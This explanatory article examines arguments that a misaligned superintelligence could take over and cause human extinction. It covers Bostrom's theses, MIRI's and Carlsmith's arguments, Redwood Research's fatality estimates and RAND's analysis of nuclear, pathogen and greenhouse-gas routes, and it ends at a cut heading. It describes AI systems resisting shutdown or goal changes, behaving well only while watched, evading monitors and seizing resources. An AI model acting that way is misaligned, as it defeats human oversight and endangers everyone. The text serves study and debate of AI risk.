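# Human extinction from superintelligence, and how it differs from gradual information degradation

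## What superintelligence, extinction and information degradation mean

Human extinction from superintelligence is a hypothetical outcome in which an artificial intelligence far more capable than people causes the death of every human. Gradual information degradation is a slow loss in people's ability to find out what is true. It does not require superintelligence, and ordinary AI systems can contribute to it.

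Suppose a company asks a superintelligent system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. The system works out that more computers would raise its chance of finding a proof, so it seizes the planet's land and electricity to build them, and everyone dies. Nobody intends this, and the system has no ill will toward anyone. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a version of this story that a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

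Gradual information degradation could happen in an ordinary town over twenty years. At the start, a resident who reads that the tap water is unsafe can ring a reporter, look up the utility's test results or ask a neighbour who works at the plant. Then the local newspaper closes. Cheap machine-written articles fill the search results, some right and some wrong, and the assistant on the resident's phone draws its answers from them. Faked recordings become so common that people stop taking real ones seriously. By the twentieth year, a resident who reads the same claim about the water has no practical way to check it. This happens without anyone dying or planning it, and without any machine in the town being cleverer than the residents.

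### Superintelligence, and where AI stands at the end of 2026

Superintelligence means AI that substantially outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, uses nearly the same definition, as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported in September 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, describes it as AI capable of outperforming the smartest humans, but does not specify how many tasks. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together would be a clear case. Because definitions differ, people who agree about what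 an AI can do may still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

No publicly known system meets the definition. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within a ten-day period in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At the start of December, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", far short of the essentially all domains the definition requires. Mowshowitz's review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its Claude model had improved a mathematical bound related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to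 67.2%, though the hypothesis remains unproved. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which relays that result, adds that no AI has yet developed its own successor without human help and that superintelligence remains hypothetical. Developers expect this to change. At a sales conference on 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, as ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported. A day earlier, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* had treated superintelligence as still to come and proposed limits on how capable it should become relative to people.

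### Why a clever system could have a deadly goal

A misaligned AI pursues goals that differ from those its developers intended. A "goal" here is the outcome that a system's choices steer towards, and the term implies nothing about feelings. Misalignment can be mild or severe. thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned", partly because it seemed very good at pleasing an automated grader, which may not be what the user wanted. Misuse is a separate problem. If a murderer builds a system that faithfully carries out the murderer's orders, the system is aligned in this sense but still lethal.

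In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that we cannot assume a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be wise enough to leave it alone. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes and a possible agent at almost every point. The thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach.

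Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp objective moral facts. So it might not act morally even if such facts exist and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

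The reply defends the thesis by limiting it to which agents are possible, not which goals real training methods will produce. Bostrom admits exceptions even to this limited claim. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In 2012 he also guessed that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human values. That guess looks less secure now that developers have trained their leading models on vast amounts of human writing.

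Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals share the same instrumental goals, so some of a superintelligence's behaviour may be predictable even if it could want almost anything. The simplest example is staying in operation. Let *p* be the chance that a system's goal is achieved if the system keeps running, and *q* the chance if someone switches it off. Whenever *p* is greater than *q*, the system has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal is. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from altering its final goal, because a later version with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. The other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, each of which makes most goals easier to reach.

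The usual illustration is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, so it has a reason to get rid of them, and their bodies contain matter that it could turn into paperclips. Capping the number of paperclips does not obviously help, because a system that must make only 32 could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as nothing else it could do served its goal better. Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety research group, described this as indifference rather than malice, since people need scarce resources to live and an AI may have other uses for those resources.

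The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that machines will have no intrinsic desire to survive unless someone programs it into them. Bostrom can accept that, because his argument needs only an instrumental reason to survive. The objection is stronger if it questions whether future systems will have lasting goals at all. Bostrom assumes a final goal that reaches some way into the future, and a system that only answers the question in front of it may have none. He also acknowledges that an agent may gain little from expanding if it has powerful rivals or lacks an efficient way to turn raw matter into something useful, and that an agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it in a bargain.

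On this account, a system's good behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe. A system whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. Bostrom argues that once it predicts it could calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change immediately, without any change in its final goal.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

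Extinction means the death of every human. A plague that killed nine people in ten would probably bring down civilisation, but would leave about 800 million survivors who might rebuild.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so it includes outcomes that everyone survives. For example, a worldwide dictatorship could use AI for surveillance and indoctrination so thoroughly that nobody could ever overthrow it. Even if the population grew, humanity would have permanently lost almost all of its potential.

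The concept of existential risk comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than of humans. A superintelligence built on Earth might itself count as such life, in which case it could kill every human without ending Earth-originating intelligent life. Kasirzadeh avoids this problem by following the philosopher Toby Ord in speaking of humanity instead. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the bar needlessly high, because disasters that cause suffering across the whole planet don't qualify if humanity outlives them. This is a fair warning against treating "not existential" as "not serious", but the term is still usable for sorting outcomes.

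Takeover means that AI systems gain enough power to decide outcomes against human will, whether or not anyone dies. For example, AI systems could control every country's power grids, banks and armies while people keep their homes, food and doctors. People could still hold elections, but the systems would disregard any result that conflicted with their own goals. If nobody could ever reverse this takeover, it would arguably also be an existential catastrophe, even without any deaths.

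People can also lose control without any seizure of power. OpenAI, quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, warned that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Humans might willingly hand over decisions, which thezvi opposes even for an aligned superintelligence. Or they might slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes their place, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

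### Where the extinction worry came from

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines dominating humanity, and the mathematician Alan Turing later warned that intelligent machines might take control. Another British mathematician, I. J. Good, described how this could happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good was more hopeful in his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us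 how to keep it under control".

Bostrom made human extinction from superintelligence a subject of systematic study. His 2002 paper suggested that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the case at length, and *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) introduced him to readers of the *New Yorker*.

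In May 2023 a one-sentence statement put the worry on front pages. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them, and the sentence suits that purpose. It does not mention superintelligence, describe a mechanism or give a probability, and the signatories' own estimates of that probability could differ widely. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people take extinction seriously, but they lend little support to any particular account of how it would happen.

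### The information environment and how it degrades

When Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, launched the statement, he named misinformation among the "immediate AI risks" and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Misinformation is one problem in the information environment, which consists of the media, records, institutions, personal channels and AI tools through which people learn what is true. In the imagined town, it was the newspaper, the utility's test results, the neighbour at the plant and the assistant on the phone.

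Information degradation is a gradual loss of reliability, variety or warranted trust in that environment, without any one actor planning the whole. Reliability falls when more of what people read is false. Variety falls when sources that look separate draw on the same material. Ten websites that repeat one machine-written article give the reader only one source, even if the article is accurate. Trust is warranted when it matches how dependable the source is, so warranted trust falls when people believe a careless chatbot or dismiss a careful laboratory, but not when they stop believing a dishonest newspaper.

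Many individual actors may still intend harm. A government that runs a propaganda campaign and a fraudster who fakes a recording both contribute to a decline in information quality that neither planned. Kasirzadeh notes that researchers usually classify such harms as "social" risks of AI, separate from existential ones, but she argues that they could accumulate into an existential catastrophe.

Deception means causing false beliefs in others because those beliefs serve a goal. A chatbot that gives the wrong date by mistake misinforms its user but doesn't deceive them. Persuasion means changing beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether true or false. A doctor who uses accurate facts to talk a patient into a vaccination persuades without deceiving. Information can also degrade without deception or persuasion, as it did when the town's newspaper closed and residents lost one of their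 ways of checking the water.

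## The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction

Bostrom's two theses are that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Human extinction would also require someone to build a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and humanity to lose a struggle against it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, argues that all of this is likely. MIRI's *The Problem*, first published in December 2024, concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the case to general readers in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

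The argument has five premises:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently.
3. With current methods, its goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
4. Pursuing those goals will bring it into conflict with humans.
5. It will win.

If all five premises are true, the result is takeover. Concluding that every human would die takes a further step, which some people who accept the premises reject.

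### Smarter than people, and pursuing goals

Computers tend to surpass human skill soon after they reach it. MIRI notes that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI expects general intelligence to follow the same pattern, because human intelligence is not a physical limit. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but a company can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI skilled at AI research could also help design its successor, which is the feedback loop that Good described in 1959.

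The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop would run away. *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), reports his argument that chipmakers are approaching physical limits on how small and dense transistors can be, and that research effort yields less than it used to. This objection is mainly about speed, since slower progress could still carry AI past the human level eventually. But speed matters for the later premises, because it determines how long people would have to study systems close to their own ability. In a comment on *The Problem*, a user of the forum LessWrong objected that even three years of working with near-human AI would make it much more complicated to say whether a takeover is likely.

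MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals because long tasks require persistence. Stockfish, the leading chess program, changes tactics when an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. To finish a year-long engineering project, a system would similarly have to keep working toward its goal when suppliers go bankrupt or designs fail. Companies want AI that can finish such projects, so they train for it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's summary of this point from their book: "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want."

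The chess example also suggests a reply, because Stockfish defends every pawn but does nothing to stop its opponent from closing the laptop. Its goal does not extend beyond the board. An AI could pursue an engineering project just as persistently and have no goals for anything after the project ends. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy, also raises the possibility that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without any of them using a broad model of the world to plan. Carlsmith still thought it 80% likely that people would have strong incentives to build systems that do plan this way. He observes that if people can only make flammable tables, they have an incentive to make those, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

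### Why the goals might be wrong

Developers of a modern AI write a learning algorithm, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well on its training tasks. Nobody writes the system's goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". An engineer can inspect every number and still not know how the system will behave in a new situation, much as parents could read their baby's entire DNA sequence without learning what the child will be like.

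MIRI supports its pessimism with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans do not care about passing on their genes above all else. They have, for example, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to manufacture junk food. Training could likewise give an AI goals that match its developers' intentions during training but diverge from them once the system has options it never had before.

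Developers correct today's systems partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. MIRI argues that this stops working when a system proposes plans too complicated for the raters to follow. Testing has a similar weakness. You would learn little about how someone would use real power by giving them power in a board game while they knew you were watching. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) claims that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this could behave well only during training.

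The evolutionary analogy is weaker than it looks. Kraus, reviewing the book for the legal and security publication Lawfare, points out that evolution had no supervising engineer who could pause it, try clever tests and make changes. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them care about it directly. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing already represents honesty and kindness in some form before developers try to make it honest or kind. Developers could also use today's AI systems to help align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the alignment problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, but Kraus thinks it hard to rule out systems clever enough to contribute useful ideas and still safe enough to use.

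A goal could also be slightly wrong without being deadly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI with strange, inhuman motives might still reject opportunities to seize power, although its author thinks that relying on this would be extremely dangerous. MIRI's claim that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals is the least secure part of the argument. The opacity of current systems is a good reason to worry, but much of the confidence in this claim comes from comparing AI training with a process that nobody was steering.

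### Conflict, and who would win

A misaligned superintelligence would actively oppose people, unlike most dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith writes, but it isn't trying to spread. A superintelligence would have reason to oppose people because they might switch it off or change its goal. MIRI adds that they might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a far more serious rival than any human. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than we do.

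But having different goals from someone is not always a reason to fight them. Suppose an AI could get 10 units of whatever it wants by working peacefully with people, 100 by taking over, and none if it tried to take over and failed. A takeover attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. As long as people and other AI systems can detect and defeat an attempt, a misaligned system may do better by trading. Carlsmith also notes that a system seeking power could get much of it peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. As the AI improves, though, its chance of success rises and the help people can offer it becomes less valuable, so good relations based only on the balance of power might not last.

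MIRI's minimum picture of a superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. MIRI expects them to beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. It concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but argues that fast thinkers would plan like the designers of space probes, who rely on simulation and careful reasoning because they get so few real tests.

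Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI company with good security might stop a system from stealing a copy of itself, and a well-run biology laboratory might refuse to make what it orders. Cheap AI monitors could read its messages for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on our side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to be misaligned too and to cooperate against us.

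People might also respond well to early failures. Carlsmith expects that AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure before any could take over, and that each incident could bring recalls, new laws and safer designs. He cites nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. An AI that was far enough ahead of humans in ability would probably win a conflict with them, but it is much less clear that an AI would get that far ahead before people noticed the danger and acted.

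### From takeover to extinction

An AI could take over without killing anyone, as in the previous section's example, where people kept their homes, food and doctors. MIRI argues that the AI would kill people because they are a threat and because they are made of useful matter, the same two reasons given in Bostrom's paperclip example. It adds that the AI's industry could kill people as a side effect, even if the AI paid them no attention, and compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. Machines that build copies of themselves could multiply until their waste heat made the planet uninhabitable, perhaps within months.

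However, keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that it would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. If the AI goes on to spread through space, that delay would reduce the resources it eventually controls by well under a billionth. For comparison, a trillionth of the world's annual economic output is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting obscure beetles. So an AI might spare us even if it cared about us only as much as we care about the beetles. The survivors' lives might still be unpleasant, since the AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

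A misaligned superintelligence might also spare humans because of trade. Redwood Research suggests that it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. A more familiar argument uses the economist David Ricardo's result that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. MIRI replies that this result fails when the stronger side would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. For example, after the car was invented, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

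The argument from slight concern faces a different problem, which is that an AI could care a little about something to do with humans without caring whether existing humans stay alive. For example, an AI with a leftover desire for human approval might satisfy it with billions of crude simulated people who do nothing but praise its work. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes raises this worry and puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about keeping us alive at no more than 10–15%. Redwood Research puts the chance that it would have at least a small motivation to do so, whether from concern or from trade, at about 85%, and the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at about 20%. These figures imply a chance of roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8) that the motivation exists and is enough. Replacing the 85% with the commenter's upper figure of 15% lowers the result to 12%.

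A slight concern for humans would also have little influence on an AI during a conflict. An AI that already ruled the planet could accept a month's delay to spare humans, but one racing three rivals for control of the solar system might lose most of its share by slowing down for a few days. Killing people might also make a takeover easier, especially for an AI that was only somewhat more capable than its opponents. A weaker AI could therefore be more likely to kill people than a stronger one, which could keep its defeated opponents alive and under guard.

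Weighing these considerations, Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average. The second figure is higher because it includes futures in which billions die and others survive. Most of the extinction risk in the estimate comes from industrial expansion. Redwood describes its notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, someone can expect an AI takeover to be horrifying without expecting extinction, which also depends heavily on whether the AI would care about us at all.

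### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith broke a related argument into six steps and gave each a probability. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands how gaining power would help those plans. Such a system need not be superintelligent, since it might be better than people at only some of these tasks. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true, so he can multiply them.

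| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
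| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The biggest reductions come from two of the 40% figures. He was unsure whether alignment would be much harder than misalignment, partly because penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He also saw a large gap between $1 trillion of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) and the defeat of the whole species.

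The answer is also sensitive to those two figures. The product drops to 1.3% if both fall from 40% to 20%, and climbs to about 21% if both rise to 80%. None of these estimates is obviously mistaken, yet the highest result is sixteen times the lowest. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

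The method can also produce estimates that are systematically too low. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so arguments with more steps tend to end in lower numbers. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who really pictured a world in which AI had already done $1 trillion of damage might put the chance of complete defeat well above 40%. And since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, the product is a minimum for the risk from power-seeking AI. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too confident. In May 2022, Carlsmith announced that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

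His figure covers any future in which AI permanently disempowers humanity and this counts as an existential catastrophe, including futures in which everyone survives, so it is not a probability of extinction. Multiplying his 5.4% chance of disempowerment by Redwood Research's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would give about a 1.4% chance of extinction. That result is only an illustration, because the two estimates come from different people and define takeover differently, but it shows how much the probability can depend on which outcome is being estimated.

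### What could break the argument

Kraus thinks the case for doom depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before superintelligence arrives. In the book's story of an AI takeover, the company does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects that an AI could be behind a devastating plague. Kraus finds this implausible. Job losses, deepfake scams or a bioterrorist attack could alarm the public long before then, and governments might respond. Developers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

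Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods proven on systems too weak to kill us may fail on the first system that is strong enough. This would be a serious problem if AI suddenly became much more capable, as humans did relative to chimpanzees. Kraus sees no proof that such a jump will happen, and if it doesn't, a step-by-step approach could keep working.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as something like a rival species. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world because people had to reorganise work and institutions around them. They also argue that nobody would hand important decisions to a system that had not proved itself on less important ones. A machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail those early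 trials. This argument answers the paperclip story well, but it is weaker against MIRI's concern about a system that understands what people want and behaves well until it no longer has to. It also assumes more patience than competing companies may have. Carlsmith expected the less responsible companies to use risky systems first and pressure the others to follow.

Bareis and colleagues criticise how researchers argue about these risks. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from a search of two academic databases in September 2024. Many of the papers treated AI as a competitor to humans, and a considerable share assumed that it would become conscious or self-aware. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, political conditions and the companies that own the infrastructure. The reviewers conclude that most of the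 futures these papers describe are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should prioritise.

The criticism about consciousness does not apply to MIRI's argument, which explicitly requires only a system that steers events towards an outcome. The criticism about physical and economic conditions does apply, because a superintelligence would need factories, electricity and chips, and the premise that it would win assumes it could get them without anyone stopping it. Still, a review of academic papers is a poor test of a case that MIRI makes mainly on its website and in a book, neither of which was in the sample. Nor is a conclusion false just because many authors argued for it badly.

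### What the published odds refer to

Well-known researchers have given very different odds of disaster, often while talking about different events.

| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, on what he would tell governments | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 | "The existential threat", with no deadline | More than 50% |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, August 2023 | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | 10% to 90% |
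| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively soon | Upward of 90% |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | More than 10% |
| Redwood Research | Extinction within 300 years, if misaligned AI has taken over | About 25% |

Yudkowsky went further than any of these when he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, according to Kraus. The figures can't simply be averaged, because MIRI's is conditional on governments failing to act and Redwood Research's on a takeover having already happened. Hinton's two figures don't show that he changed his mind, because one covers an existential threat with no deadline and the other only extinction within twenty years.

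These numbers are judgments rather than measurements. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can count how many were wet. There is no comparable record for superintelligence, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. The people who offer estimates are also not a random sample. Carlsmith notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that he took the job of studying it because he worried too.

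Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers make such guesses seem objective and make the people who offer them look like experts on the future. One paper in their review speculates that one kind of AI system could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%, which is far more precise than anyone could justify. Carlsmith accepts that his own figures are unstable, but he prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk", which readers can interpret however they like. If someone puts 80% where he put 40%, they can both see exactly where they disagree.

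## Whether any physical means could kill every human

A superintelligence with a reason to kill everyone would also need a way to do it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether any AI could have the means to do so. Vermeer led the project at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

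Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Their reasoning, Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might plausibly have. The team then tried to disprove the hypothesis by taking three threats commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and working out what an AI would have to do for each to cause human extinction, rather than only the collapse of civilisation.

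The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and deliberately left out whether it would want to. Their analysis therefore applies both to a misaligned AI and to a human who uses AI to commit the murders.

The hypothesis is hard to refute as worded, because a scenario that might work is not "conclusively" a threat, and nobody can describe a method that no human has thought of.

### Nuclear weapons

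Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads in total. RAND considered what would happen if an AI launched all of them and concluded that some people would most likely survive the explosions, the radioactive fallout and the nuclear winter, a long period of cold caused by smoke blocking the sun. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison offers only limited reassurance, because nobody knows how much ash humanity could survive.

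The RAND team considered three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government could give the AI a role in launch decisions, the AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it could break into the control systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

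Whether weapons could kill every human depends on how many exist. The Debrief reported that Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that today's arsenals could probably not cause extinction. He added that a country could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly would, if it really wanted to. RAND's conclusion is therefore less reassuring if an AI controlled a large country's factories for many years.

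### Pathogens

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a pandemic would have to kill all but one person in every two million, a far higher death rate than any natural plague has caused.

RAND nonetheless judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is isolation. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the pathogens would not reach all of them. The AI would then have to find the survivors and kill them some other way, after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

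In the report, the team says it could not determine whether pandemics are a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". In his article, Vermeer calls them a plausible extinction threat, which is a little stronger but compatible with the report if "plausible" means only "possible".

Humanity could face a high risk of extinction even after a catastrophe that left enough people to recover. If 4,000 survivors lived in a hundred separate places, each group would have about forty people, and the groups might never find one another. The RAND team also warns that a small population without a working society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

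### Greenhouse gases

RAND did not consider ordinary climate change an extinction threat, even if an AI sped it up, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tons of them, less than the mass of plastic humanity produces every year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans.

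Malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to do harm, is the strongest challenge to the team's hypothesis, which relied on people being adaptable and spread out. Neither would help if the whole planet became too hot. The report calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

To get that far, an AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors. The comparison with plastic shows that industry could handle the quantity, but it also suggests that production on that scale would be hard to conceal. The paper identifies a threat that could kill everyone, but it gives no convincing account of how an AI would carry it out and states that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" here.

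They also accept that a capable attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. Someone who judges the three cases separately could therefore underestimate the danger.

### What an AI would need

The RAND team lists four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. An objective to cause extinction.
2. Control of the key physical systems, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants.
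3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. The ability to carry on without humans, because it would have to deal with the survivors after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer says an AI without all four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that has all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The fourth looks especially demanding at present because AI depends on people to generate its electricity and repair its machines. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper comparing how people with opposing views on AI risk reason, recounts one speaker's argument that this dependence protects us. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can survive without human infrastructure, so that if civilisation then collapsed, some humans would outlive the AI.

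That argument holds for an AI that acts too early, but an AI could wait until robots were able to maintain it. In a separate publication on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. Better robots could make it easier for an AI to control physical systems and to do without people. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* sees no realistic way for present-day AI to kill everyone, but someone could agree with that and still worry about AI in a world full of capable robots.

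The first requirement is too strict if it means that an AI must want people dead for its own sake. An AI that killed everyone to stop them from switching it off would have extinction as an instrumental goal, and that would be enough. MIRI's example of self-copying machines that overheat the planet is a harder case for RAND, because the AI would have no objective to kill anyone. However, that AI would already need enough power to cover the Earth in machinery without anyone stopping it. RAND's list makes most sense for an AI that sets out to kill everyone while people can still resist.

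### Taking over first

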